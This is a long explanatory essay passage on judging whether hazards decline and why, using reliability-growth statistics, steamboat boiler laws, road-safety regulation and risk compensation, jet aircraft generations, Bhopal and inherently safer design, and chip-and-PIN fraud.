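The exponents near 1 are also weak evidence. Once the early burst is over, E is fixed, so E/t falls in proportion to 1/t whether or not anyone is still improving the machine. An exponent near 1 is therefore consistent with an early excess that has ended, whatever ended it. An exponent above 1 is impossible in this model, but Jones explains that subtracting too high a floor can produce one.

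### Finding the floor

A cumulative average keeps falling long after the true rate has levelled off. Suppose a machine fails ten times in its first ten hours and once every ten hours after that. From the tenth hour its true rate is a constant 0.1 per hour, but its cumulative rate falls 43 per cent, from 0.19 after 100 hours to 0.109 after 1,000. On a Duane plot, the line between those two points has a slope of −0.24, which an engineer could easily mistake for steady growth in reliability.

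The remedy is to calculate the rate separately for successive periods, as the Department of Defense recommends doing alongside any fitted curve. In Crow's full record, the four successive periods of 100 hours had 14, 15, 10 and 17 failures. Apart from the burst in the first few hours, there is no sign of a decline. Statistical tests of the whole record also show no significant decline. The estimate of β is 0.93, and the handbook describes the reliability growth as small but statistically significant. However, the chi-squared statistic is 120.8 on 112 degrees of freedom, well below the 5 per cent critical value of about 137.7. The Laplace statistic is +0.17, which points very slightly towards a rising rate.

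Jones's method also depends heavily on the floor the analyst assumes. Using only the first five of Crow's failures, he tried several floors until the exponent came out at 1. With a floor of zero the exponent was 0.55, with 0.16 it was 0.84, and with 0.22 it was 1.23. The best fit was a floor of 0.1965 failures per hour, about 46% higher than the 0.135 that the later record gave. The power law gave a rather better forecast here. Fitted to the first ten failures, it predicts about 50 failures by hour 400, which is closer to the actual 56 than the 71 predicted by a constant rate.

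Even a long, flat record gives only a rough estimate of the floor. There were 27 failures in the last 200 hours, or 0.135 per hour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.20. Analysts who report a floor should include its confidence interval and check that the rate was flat over the period used to calculate it.

A flat rate may also mean that nobody was fixing the causes. The handbook lists what engineers did about each of Crow's 56 failures. Fourteen came from causes they fixed during the test, and 42 from causes they left alone until the test ended.

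| Failures from | First 200 hours | Last 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Causes fixed during the test | 12 | 2 |
| Causes not fixed during the test | 17 | 25 |

The chi-squared statistic for the first group is 54.6, against a critical value of 41.3, so the decline in its failure rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the decline could come from how engineers sorted the failures, since they often fix problems that appear early and postpone those that appear late. But the fixes probably worked too, because only one of the 12 causes that engineers fixed during the test produced more than one failure, compared with ten of the 16 that they planned to fix afterwards.

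Those 16 postponed causes produced 32 of the 56 failures. The handbook projects that fixing them after the test would cut the failure rate from 0.130 to 0.092 per hour. That is about a third below the floor of 0.135 that Jones found in the same record. The projection relies on engineers' judgement that their fixes would remove an average of 72 per cent of each cause's failure rate, so it may be optimistic. Still, much of Jones's floor came from the engineers postponing fixes until after the test, and the machine could reach a lower rate.

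### Moving from one machine to a whole technology

Records for a whole technology usually come as yearly totals, without the time of each accident, but they can still be used to test for a trend. In a Department of Defense example, inspectors checked an aircraft every 20 flight hours and found 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures in turn. The estimate of β is 0.75. If we assign each failure to the middle of its interval, the Laplace statistic is about −2.0, enough to reject a constant rate at the 5 per cent level.

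The choice of scale against which accidents are plotted matters more. Kvaløy and Lindqvist note that a car's failures will probably form quite different patterns when plotted against calendar time, operating time, mileage or repair cost. For a technology whose use is growing, the scale should be cumulative exposure, such as total miles driven. On a calendar scale, a constant accident rate per mile looks like a worsening hazard because people drive more each year. Exposure must also be counted from the technology's first use, because the power law describes a fall that is steepest at the beginning. This is difficult for American cars because nobody estimated mileage before 1923.

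The recorded accident rate tracks the true rate only if the share of accidents that operators report stays stable. If they report nine accidents in ten during the first years and about half that share later, the recorded rate halves while the true rate stays the same. When a new law makes reporting compulsory, the reported share rises, which can hide a real improvement. Neither the Laplace test nor the chi-squared test can detect these changes in reporting, because both use only recorded failures. An analyst can reduce the problem by tracking a harm that is hard to hide, such as deaths, and checking whether less severe accidents follow the same trend.

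The basic design also has to stay the same. Crow's model allows for many small fixes to one machine, but it does not fit a record with large jumps, and ReliaWiki limits it to a single phase of testing. The handbook allows engineers to start a new growth curve only when new conditions bring a new set of failure causes, or when the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. A technology in general use may go through many such restarts. Suppose a manufacturer brings out a new model every two years, and each model begins at 10 accidents per million hours and improves to 2. The rate for all its machines together could stay between 2 and 10 indefinitely, even though each model improves. The analyst would have to plot each model separately to see that the release schedule caused the plateau. The mix of uses has to stay similar too, because moving a machine from easy work to hard work can raise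 its failure rate without any change in its quality.

Pooling machines with different accident rates can also make a test detect a trend that doesn't exist. Kvaløy and Lindqvist simulated groups of five systems that had no trend but differed in their failure rates. Tests that treated the five as identical often had false-positive rates above 10 per cent, rather than the intended 5 per cent. Versions that allowed each system its own rate performed reasonably well. Before pooling, analysts can test whether all the systems have similar values of β, as ReliaSoft's *Hypothesis Tests* describes.

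Both trend tests also assume that accidents happen independently. Road deaths are not independent, because one crash can kill several people and a recession or a pandemic affects drivers everywhere at once. If they were independent, chance would move a yearly total of 36,640 by only about half a per cent. American deaths per mile rose by about a fifth in 2020, so a constant rate with independent deaths does not fit the years since 2014. A steady decline does not fit either, because the rate was about the same in 2025 as in 2014. The rate rose sharply and then came back down rather than staying flat, so these years do not identify a floor. Although tens of thousands of people died in each of those years, the rate had only one or two large swings, which are too few to establish a long-term trend.

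Extending Crow's curve into the future assumes that people will keep fixing the system. Under the model, the failure rate stays at its current level if they stop. Kvaløy and Lindqvist, citing Ascher and Feingold, add that a trend over a limited period may be part of a slow oscillation. A low β is good evidence that a rate has fallen, but forecasting the rate also requires knowing why it fell.

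## Finding out what made the rate fall

An accident record alone cannot show which of several possible causes made the rate fall. To try to separate the causes, historians of steam boilers have compared dates and countries, road-safety researchers have studied what followed a new law or device, and aircraft makers have compared successive generations of aircraft design.

### Steam boilers

Early in the nineteenth century, engineers raised boiler pressures from about 10 pounds per square inch to more than 30, and explosions became common. Boilers had safety valves to release steam when the pressure got too high, but Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports that it was not unusual for attendants to put bricks on the valves to raise the pressure. One factory inspector doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure he worked at, and knew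 of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

Even a working safety valve gave little protection when the water ran low, because the fire then heated metal with no water behind it, and the hot metal could fail at ordinary pressure. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), most steamboat explosions on the western rivers of the United States happened at or near docks because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft. They stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning.

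Fusible plugs came closer to addressing the real cause. They contained an alloy that was supposed to melt and give a warning when the boiler overheated, but it was difficult to make one that melted at the right temperature. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) follows one such device, the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which the US Treasury had installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. It apparently worked badly. The boats' engineers called it an "intolerable nuisance" and had ended its use by the early 1860s.

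The Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, investigated the causes of explosions from 1831 to 1836 with money from the Treasury. Its team, led by the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache, even blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen. Many people had believed that it did, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team also found that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. When water was injected into very hot steam, the pressure dropped, contrary to another popular theory that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. Langlois and colleagues take these findings from John Burke's 1966 history, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*.

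The Institute also found that the usual way of checking the water level was unreliable. Engineers opened small taps, called gauge cocks, at different heights on the boiler to see whether water or steam came out. The forum discussion *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* explains that hot water from a high-pressure boiler flashes into steam as it escapes, so only an experienced operator can tell the two apart. A glass tube showed the level much better if the crew kept it free of sediment.

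In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Nancy Leveson (1994), a computer scientist who studies safety, compares early boilers with software that controls dangerous machinery. She argues that in both cases engineers began using the technology before they understood how it failed, and added safety measures without good evidence that the measures worked. The comparison is limited because steam and iron behave the same way in every boiler, so one set of experiments could help the whole industry, whereas engineers may learn little about one program from a flaw in another.

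Even sound knowledge took years to reach the people who needed it. The Institute's report appeared in its own journal and in only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that a wider public began to understand why boilers burst only then.

### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the Moselle near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The law required inspections twice a year but gave no criteria for passing them. The inspector's only pay for this work was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection, so inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also made owners liable for damages, exposed crew members to manslaughter charges, and treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner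 could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

The 1852 law created a federal inspection service. Each year, inspectors had to fill every boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Unlike a visual check, this test would burst a weak boiler while it held no steam. Inspectors could order changes at any time, and could also license engineers and pilots. Boats had to have an adequate water supply for their boilers and a safety valve in a locked case, so that nobody could weigh it down. Boilermakers had to use iron plate stamped with its quality.

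The table averages the yearly explosion rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. The table leaves out 1830 because the mileage printed for that year matches the one for 1828, probably because of a copying error.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 |
| 1834–1838 | 23 |
| 1839–1843 | 10 |
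| 1848–1852 | 8 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 |

The explosion rate had already halved in the decade before the 1838 law, and the law's inspections were nearly worthless. A simple before-and-after comparison would still make the law appear to have more than halved the rate. Langlois and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for the trend over time, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. They found no significant effect of the 1838 law, though with only 36 yearly rates they could have missed a modest one. After 1852 the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than the model would otherwise predict. As a check, they tried false dates for the 1852 law. They found no significant drop at 1848 or 1850, and a weaker drop at 1854 and 1856 than at 1852.

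This is good evidence that something changed in about 1852, but the law was not the only possible cause. In the years just before, boat owners had widely adopted a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers while a boat was stopped. Glass gauges that stayed clear had become practical, and wrought iron had replaced cast iron in the ends of boilers. The average boat was little more than three years old, so new equipment could spread through the fleet within a few years and make the rate fall as abruptly as the inspectors might have.

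The law may also have hastened a fall that was coming anyway. Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier trend beyond 1852 and got expected rates of 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853 and 3.7 for 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years, so the expected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice it in 1860.

The law's effect is also hard to judge because Congress acted after disasters, and deaths usually fall after an exceptionally bad period whatever legislators do. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act passed. On the western rivers, the rates and mileages imply about 238 deaths in 1852, 10 in 1853 and 114 in 1854, so comparing only the first two years would make the law seem to have almost eliminated the danger.

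Crediting the law as a whole does not show which provisions worked. The explosion rate was low while the Treasury was promoting the Evans guard, but Bernhardt's account suggests that the guard did little to keep it low. Langlois and colleagues think the pressure test was the most important provision.

### British boilers and American boilers

Most British factory boilers improved without compulsory inspection. By Bartrip's figures, land boiler explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, though the rise partly reflects better records and more boilers. Deaths fell from about 1870, even though steam use was still growing quickly, and averaged 33 a year between 1881 and 1885, compared with 71 a year in the 1860s.

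In 1855, Manchester steam users founded an association to inspect members' boilers, partly to keep the government from doing it. But an insurance executive estimated that in 1870 fewer than 20,000 of the country's boilers, out of at least 100,000, had any independent inspection. Deaths were already falling by the time Parliament passed the *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* (Irish Statute Book), which required little of owners beyond reporting an explosion within 24 hours. The Act let the Board of Trade investigate the cause but did not require boilers to be inspected before an explosion.

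Bartrip lists many possible reasons for the fall. Boilermakers replaced wrought iron with mild steel from 1865, drilled their rivet holes and riveted by machine. Private inspection, better-trained workers, improved medical care and a new law on employers' liability may also have helped, and he could not separate their effects. In his figures, explosions fell by only a fifth between the 1860s and 1881–1885, from 48 a year to 38, while deaths fell by more than half. Stronger boilers would mainly have reduced the number of explosions, so the drop in deaths per explosion suggests that blasts were becoming smaller, fewer people were standing near them, more of the injured survived, or owners had begun to report minor explosions.

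Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reports that 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people. Bartrip's figures for Britain that year are 36 explosions and 71 deaths. Relative to population, the American death toll was about two and a half times as high, but without a count of American boilers we can't say how much more dangerous each one was. The figures often quoted for about 1905, 14 deaths in Britain and 383 in the United States, come from a secondary source and also lack a count of American boilers.

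Compulsory inspection can't explain the gap in 1880, since neither country required it nationally for land boilers. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions*, from 1869, says the supervision of American land boilers under state laws was so inefficient that it amounted to almost nothing. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written about 1916, blamed an American habit of haste and the rapid growth of industry. He thought British laws and working conditions had been more stable, but gave no figures to test this.

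American boilers later became much safer as laws became stricter and engineers learned more. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) reports that explosions were still increasing steeply when a boiler destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, killing 58 people. An inspection three months earlier had missed the defect. Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1914 that most states made law. Explosions had almost disappeared by about 1970, even though typical pressures in power stations had risen to about 16 times the nineteenth-century maximum. Legislators could order an inspection in 1908, but inspectors had no good way to find a crack inside the metal until engineers developed radiography and ultrasonic testing.

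### The 1966 road-safety laws

American road-safety campaigns before the 1960s focused on drivers' mistakes. William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal road-safety agency, treated road deaths as a public health problem. A crash injures people when it transfers more energy to the body than the body can withstand, so a designer can prevent the injury without preventing the crash. Haddon drew up a grid with rows for the time before, during and after a crash, and columns for the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. If a drunk driver hits a tree, an investigator using the grid would ask about his drinking and his brakes, but also about his seat belt, the steering column in front of his chest, where the tree stood and how quickly the ambulance came.

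In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set standards for new vehicles, and the Highway Safety Act, which required states to have safety programmes in order to receive grants. From 1968 new cars had to have equipment including seat belts and steering columns that absorbed energy in a collision.

Deaths per mile fell faster after the laws than just before them. National Safety Council figures, reprinted by Langlois and colleagues, show 5.98 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1957, 5.50 in 1967 and 3.35 in 1977, a fall of 8 per cent in the first decade and 39 per cent in the second. But the rate had already fallen by 43 per cent between the mid-1940s and 1957, so the comparison depends on the baseline. In the 1970s there was also an oil crisis, a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour and more miles of interstate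 highway, where fewer people die per mile than on ordinary roads. New-car standards take effect gradually, as owners replace old cars, so a sudden drop in a single year would point to some other cause.

### Peltzman and risk compensation

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the vehicle standards had not reduced deaths at all. He fitted a model to the death rates of 1947 to 1965, using variables such as income, speed, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, and projected it to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the new equipment, but Peltzman found that actual deaths were about as high as his model predicted they would be without it.

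His explanation was that protected drivers take more risks, because a crash is likely to hurt them less. This is called risk compensation, and it resembles Smeed's theory that drivers use up each improvement in cars and roads. If s is the share of deaths a device would prevent with no change in behaviour, and a is the share it actually prevents, then

offset = 1 − a/s

An offset of 0 means drivers behave as before, and an offset of 1 means their extra risk-taking cancels the whole benefit. The engineering studies implied an s of about 17 per cent, since 20 per cent more deaths without the equipment is the same as 17 per cent fewer with it. Peltzman's a was close to zero, so his offset was close to 1.

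Peltzman's projection is the weak point because he had only 19 years of data for several variables, and a small error in the projected trend could hide a saving of 17 per cent. The standards also had less effect to detect in 1972, because many cars on the road predated them and most people with seat belts did not wear them.

Peltzman's theory also predicts harm to people outside the car, who face the extra risk without the extra protection. His yearly data showed some sign of this, with fewer deaths among occupants and more among pedestrians, but his comparison between states did not. The longer record gives the theory little support. In figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, pedestrian deaths per vehicle mile fell by about three-quarters between 1975 and 2009, slightly more than deaths among people in passenger vehicles. Over much of that time, seat-belt use rose from about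 one in seven people to more than four in five. People may have walked less, but a large effect from riskier driving should still have been visible. The rise in pedestrian deaths after 2009 fits Peltzman's prediction better, but it was three times as steep after dark as in daylight, and drivers who feel well protected should take more risks in daylight too.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea more directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), using the different dates at which states made belts compulsory. They found that belt use reduced deaths, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. But the number of lives saved was well below the federal estimate. One possible reason is that cautious drivers are the first to wear belts, so comparing people who wear them with people who do not overstates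 how effective belts are. A smaller fall in deaths than expected therefore does not by itself show that drivers are compensating.

Drivers may offset more of a safety device's benefit when they can feel the device working. Anti-lock brakes change how a car stops on a wet road, whereas a collapsible steering column does nothing until a crash. In a 1980s trial in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as those without, and their drivers braked and accelerated more sharply. Taxi drivers know their cars unusually well, so other motorists might respond less.

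Drink-driving rules gave researchers a better comparison, because they should affect some hours much more than others. Britain introduced roadside breath tests in October 1967. H. Laurence Ross, Donald Campbell and Gene Glass found that casualties dropped abruptly on weekend nights but hardly changed during commuting hours, when the pubs were closed. Better cars or roads would have reduced casualties at both times. Ross later concluded that much of the effect wore off within a few years, as drivers learned how seldom the police tested anyone.

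### Jet aircraft by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958*, published in February 2026, covers Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers and sorts them into four generations. The first had dials and simple autopilots, and the second had better autopilots and automatic throttles. The third added electronic displays, computerised navigation and systems that warn of high ground. The fourth uses computers to carry the pilot's commands to the controls (fly-by-wire) and to keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude.

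| Generation | In service from | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | 0.04 | 2025 |

These rates reflect both the design of the aircraft and the period in which they flew. The figure for the first generation covers the 1970s, when all aircraft had poorer weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training than they do now. Only generations three and four have figures for the same ten years, and over that period the newer generation's rate was less than a third of the older one's.

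Airbus' argument that technology made the rate fall relies more on which types of accident became rarer. Between generations two and three, the rate of controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water, fell by 87 per cent. Between generations three and four, loss of control in flight fell by 91 per cent and runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, fell by 60 per cent. The pattern fits the purpose of each technology, since terrain warnings should prevent flight into terrain and fly-by-wire limits should prevent loss of control.

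However, these percentages appear to compare averages over each generation's whole service life, which favours the newer design. Suppose two designs are equally safe in any given year, with an accident rate of 1.0 in an early period and 0.2 in a later one. If the older design made half its flights in each period, its average is 0.6. If the newer one made only a tenth of its flights in the early period, its average is 0.28, which is 53 per cent lower even though the designs are equally safe.

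Comparing both generations of aircraft over the same ten years removes this problem, and fly-by-wire aircraft still have the better record. In the decade to 2025, third-generation aircraft had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights. At that rate, fourth-generation aircraft, which are fly-by-wire, would have had about six for every 100 million flights. Airbus counts none in the whole decade, which would rarely happen by luck alone.

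Runway excursions help show how much factors other than fly-by-wire matter. Airbus' system for preventing overruns was on only 18 per cent of the world's fleet in 2025, so it can explain only part of the 60 per cent fall in excursions. Later dates, better airlines and better training probably explain much of the rest. If the same factors also cut loss of control by 60 per cent, 40 per cent of the third-generation rate would remain. The actual figure is 9 per cent, so fly-by-wire would have to explain a further reduction of about three-quarters. This estimate is rough because training may affect the two types of accident differently and fly-by-wire may also help pilots to land.

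A similar calculation suggests that the spread of safer equipment does not fully explain the fall in the rate of flight-into-terrain accidents. Over 20 years, the share of flights on aircraft with computerised navigation and terrain warnings rose from 68 to 99 per cent. If this equipment cuts the risk by 87 per cent, its spread would have lowered the overall rate by about 66 per cent, but the rate fell by 94 per cent. Better versions of the warning system, better training or the retirement of the worst-run aircraft must account for the rest. Airbus itself attributes aviation's safety record partly to regulation, training and safety culture.

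Differences between airlines are the hardest factor to rule out. Airlines that can afford new aircraft may also have better maintenance, more experienced crews and stricter regulators. An independent analyst would need to compare both generations within the same airline, on similar routes and in the same years. Airbus has an interest in the answer, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Its web page *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* places the recent Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, so the comparison is partly between manufacturers rather than between old and new aircraft.

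The rates also depend on what Airbus excludes. It leaves out sabotage, terrorism, military action and suicide, so its figures omit the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which the co-pilot deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain, killing 150 people. That is reasonable in a study of accidents, but it means the rates measure only part of the danger of flying. Airbus also left out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 after losing engine thrust, because investigators had not yet established the cause. That crash killed 260 people, while the three fatal accidents Airbus counted that year killed 83 in total.

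The 787 belongs to the fourth generation, whose fatal accident rate is calculated from very few accidents. These aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, their busiest year, so they made at most about 210 million in the decade. A rate of 0.04 per million is therefore at most about nine fatal accidents. Excluding accidents that killed only people on the ground lowers the rate to 0.02, or at most about five accidents. Adding the 787 accident would raise that lower rate by at least a fifth. The fourth generation would still have the better record, but the size of its lead is much less certain than the published rates suggest.

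### Knowledge, compulsion and upkeep

Craftsmen first made steamboat boilers safer through small practical changes that did not require scientific understanding, and the explosion rate halved before the Franklin Institute's findings had spread. Understanding mattered more for dangers that practice did not reveal, such as hidden cracks. To set fly-by-wire limits, engineers likewise had to know, before the aircraft flew, which manoeuvres would put it out of control.

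Legal requirements mattered most where the people who could prevent an accident had little reason to do so. British factory owners adopted better boilers without an inspection law, because an explosion could destroy their premises. But insurers told Parliament that some owners kept using boilers that had failed an inspection, and that most were reluctant to stop production even for an examination. In aviation, almost every flight now has terrain warnings, which regulators require, but the optional system for preventing runway overruns has reached less than a fifth of the fleet in 18 years.

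Some improvements are part of the product and last as long as it does. An energy-absorbing steering column will still work if the government abolishes the standard that required it, although manufacturers might leave it out of the next model. Other improvements last only while inspection and enforcement continue. Fitch reports that in 1915, a century after high-pressure boilers came into use, inspectors of insured American boilers found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. In 1,489 cases the safety valve was overloaded. The insurers' low losses therefore depended on people finding and correcting the same kinds of faults year after year.

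Repealing a rule is the most direct test of whether it is still needed. In 1976 Congress stopped penalising states that did not require motorcyclists to wear helmets, and many states weakened or repealed their laws. *The Repeal of Helmet Use Laws and Increased Motorcyclist Mortality in the United States, 1975–1978* (Watson, Zador and Wilks, 1980) found that motorcyclist deaths typically rose by almost 40 per cent afterwards. Helmets were still available and people still knew how they worked, but many riders stopped wearing them. Aviation has had no comparable repeal, so nobody knows how much its low accident rate depends on the present training, maintenance and regulation.

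## Judging from its cause whether a hazard can be removed

People often understand how a hazard does harm well before its accident record is long enough to show a trend. Anyone who knew the physics of 1900 could have worked out what a crash at 40 miles per hour does to a person, without waiting for decades of road deaths. Understanding how a hazard does harm also helps people judge whether engineers could remove it or only reduce it.

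Five questions about a hazard's mechanism help in judging whether it can be removed: Is the danger a defect, or the same property that makes the technology useful? Does an adversary adapt to each fix? Do the people in control bear the harm? Do failures give clear feedback? Is the system both complex and tightly coupled? Each answer needs to be checked, because a plausible mechanism can still be wrong, as the hydrogen theory of boiler explosions was.

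### Is the danger a defect or the useful property?

A moving car has kinetic energy

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A car of 1,500 kilograms has about 135 kilojoules at 30 mph and 540 at 60 mph, four times as much for twice the speed. In a crash, something has to absorb that energy. A pedestrian weighs so little compared with a car that a frontal impact throws them to roughly the car's speed. A person would reach the same speed by falling from a height of v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That height is about 4 metres for an impact at 20 mph, 9 metres at 30 mph and 16 metres at 40 mph.

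The table gives the impact speeds at which a pedestrian's risk of death reaches each level. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Tefft, 2013) used American crashes from 1994 to 1998. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) used 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022.

| Risk of death | 1994–1998 crashes (mph) | 2015–2022 crashes (mph) |
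|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.1 | 31.3 |
| 25% | 32.5 | 36.8 |
| 50% | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| 75% | 48.0 | 47.9 |
| 90% | 54.6 | 53.4 |

Over about two decades, the impact speed at which half of pedestrians die rose by less than 2 mph, and the speeds at which most die did not rise at all. The risk of death fell more at lower speeds. An impact at 24 mph killed about 10 per cent of pedestrians in the older data, and the newer curve implies about 3 per cent. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the newer sample is small and the two studies covered different mixes of vehicles.

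Drivers want speed from a car, so engineers cannot remove it as they would a defect. Slowing from 30 to 25 mph cuts the car's kinetic energy by 31 per cent but makes the journey take 20 per cent longer. Engineers can instead keep that energy from reaching people. Monfort and Mueller cite a study in which vehicles with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes, but the same research found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more.

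Many chemical hazards can be removed or reduced by changing the materials or the process. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, questioned in a lecture why factories kept such large stocks of dangerous material. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes the approach that grew out of this lecture, called inherently safer design. A designer can substitute a safer material, use less of the dangerous one, run the process under milder conditions, or simplify the plant. Replacing a flammable solvent with water, for example, removes the fire hazard. Other protections leave the hazard in place and are meant to contain it. They can be passive, such as a wall around a tank; active, such as a sprinkler;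 or procedures that staff must follow.

The most important example is methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. The Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India made pesticides from MIC and stored a large quantity of it. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank and more than 40 tons of MIC escaped. The National Research Council reports that the gas killed close to 3,800 residents immediately and harmed many thousands more.

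Four systems should have prevented or limited the release, and none did. If four protections fail independently and each is out of action 10% of the time, all four will be out together only 0.01% of the time. But if poor maintenance disables all four together 1% of the time, the plant is unprotected at least a hundred times as often. A fifth protection helps little if the same managers neglect it too.

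MIC's reactivity was useful because it turned the other ingredients into pesticide, but keeping a full tank of it was not. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, called the storage of such intermediates "convenient but not essential", and summed up his approach as "what you don't have, can't leak". According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used the MIC as soon as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe.

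The best way to check whether a danger is a defect is to look for someone who gets the same benefit without it. The National Research Council describes one such producer, a Texas plant that generates methyl isocyanate (MIC) and uses it up moments later. If nobody has managed this, the next best check is to ask how much of the benefit is lost when the dangerous quantity is halved.

A removable hazard may still last for decades. Many companies cut their stocks of hazardous chemicals after Bhopal, but a plant of similar design at Institute, West Virginia, kept storing methyl isocyanate (MIC). In 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris against the shield around an MIC tank. Bayer, which then owned the plant, had considered alternatives, but some gave a less pure product, and the process it chose produced much less wastewater. Bayer gave up plans to restart MIC production only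 in 2011, after residents sued and delays threatened that year's sales. Cutting stocks can also mean more deliveries, which move part of the risk to the roads.

Kletz found that new equipment spread slowly even when it was cheaper and safer. A compact rotating device called Higee could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment while holding a smaller amount of hazardous liquid. But distillation was a small part of a project's total cost, and managers did not want to risk delaying a whole plant for a small saving.

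### Does an adversary adapt to each fix?

A crack in one boiler does not move to another when an inspector finds it. A thief who can no longer use one method may well switch to a second. If a fix closes a route that caused harm h, and attackers move a share r of that harm to other routes, the net gain is

h × (1 − r)

This resembles Peltzman's offset for drivers, except that attackers are looking for a way around the fix.

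British card fraud is a well-measured case. From late 2003 banks replaced signatures and magnetic stripes with a chip and a personal identification number (PIN), and by early 2006 most shoppers had to use the PIN. The card industry's figures show what happened to losses, in millions of pounds:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and stolen cards | 114 | 69 | 54 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 99 | 170 |
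| Purchases by phone, post or internet | 151 | 213 | 328 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 427 | 610 |

The total also includes smaller types of fraud, such as the theft of new cards from the post. Losses on lost and stolen cards fell by more than half, so the PIN worked as intended. Counterfeiting fell at first, then rose as criminals copied the magnetic stripe still on the new cards and used the copies in countries without chip readers. Fraud on remote purchases, where the chip gave no protection, more than doubled.

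Data ending in 2006 would have shown the hazard declining, but in 2008 total losses were 21 per cent higher than in 2004. They then fell to about £440 million in 2009, so thieves' adaptation did not cancel every improvement. Internet shopping was also growing quickly, which would have increased remote fraud even if no thief had changed methods. These figures are losses rather than rates, and they can't separate the effect of thieves changing methods from that of the growth in internet shopping.

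Measuring harm separately for each method of attack can show whether attackers are switching to methods that a fix leaves open. They probably are if harm through those methods rises soon after the fix, and faster than the methods' legitimate use. Removing the target altogether avoids this problem. The US Department of Homeland Security took an interest in inherently safer design because terrorists cannot release a chemical that a factory does not hold.

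### Do those who control the hazard bear its harm?

Suppose a fix costs c a year and prevents harm worth H, of which a share s would fall on the person deciding whether to pay for it. Someone who considers only their own costs will pay if

c < s × H

A guard that costs £1 million a year and prevents £5 million of harm a year is worth having. But if the machine's owner would bear only a tenth of that harm, the guard saves the owner only £500,000 a year, so the owner has no financial reason to buy it. Liability laws, insurance premiums and fines work by increasing the share of the harm that the owner bears. They have little effect on people who cannot pay, such as many early steamboat owners.

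Tall vehicles on American roads are a current example of a hazard that buyers have little reason to weigh, because it falls on other people. Sport utility vehicles grew from 30 to 57 per cent of registered passenger vehicles between 2010 and 2023. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, the front edge of the hood was 33 centimetres higher on the median pickup truck than on the median car. That difference raised a struck pedestrian's estimated risk of serious injury or death from 29 to 60 per cent. The estimated risk of death alone rose from 2.7 to 12 per cent, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the explanation.

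Most of the people killed at Bhopal lived outside the factory fence. Local officials knew of some of the safety problems and could have enforced stronger standards, but they feared losing a large employer.

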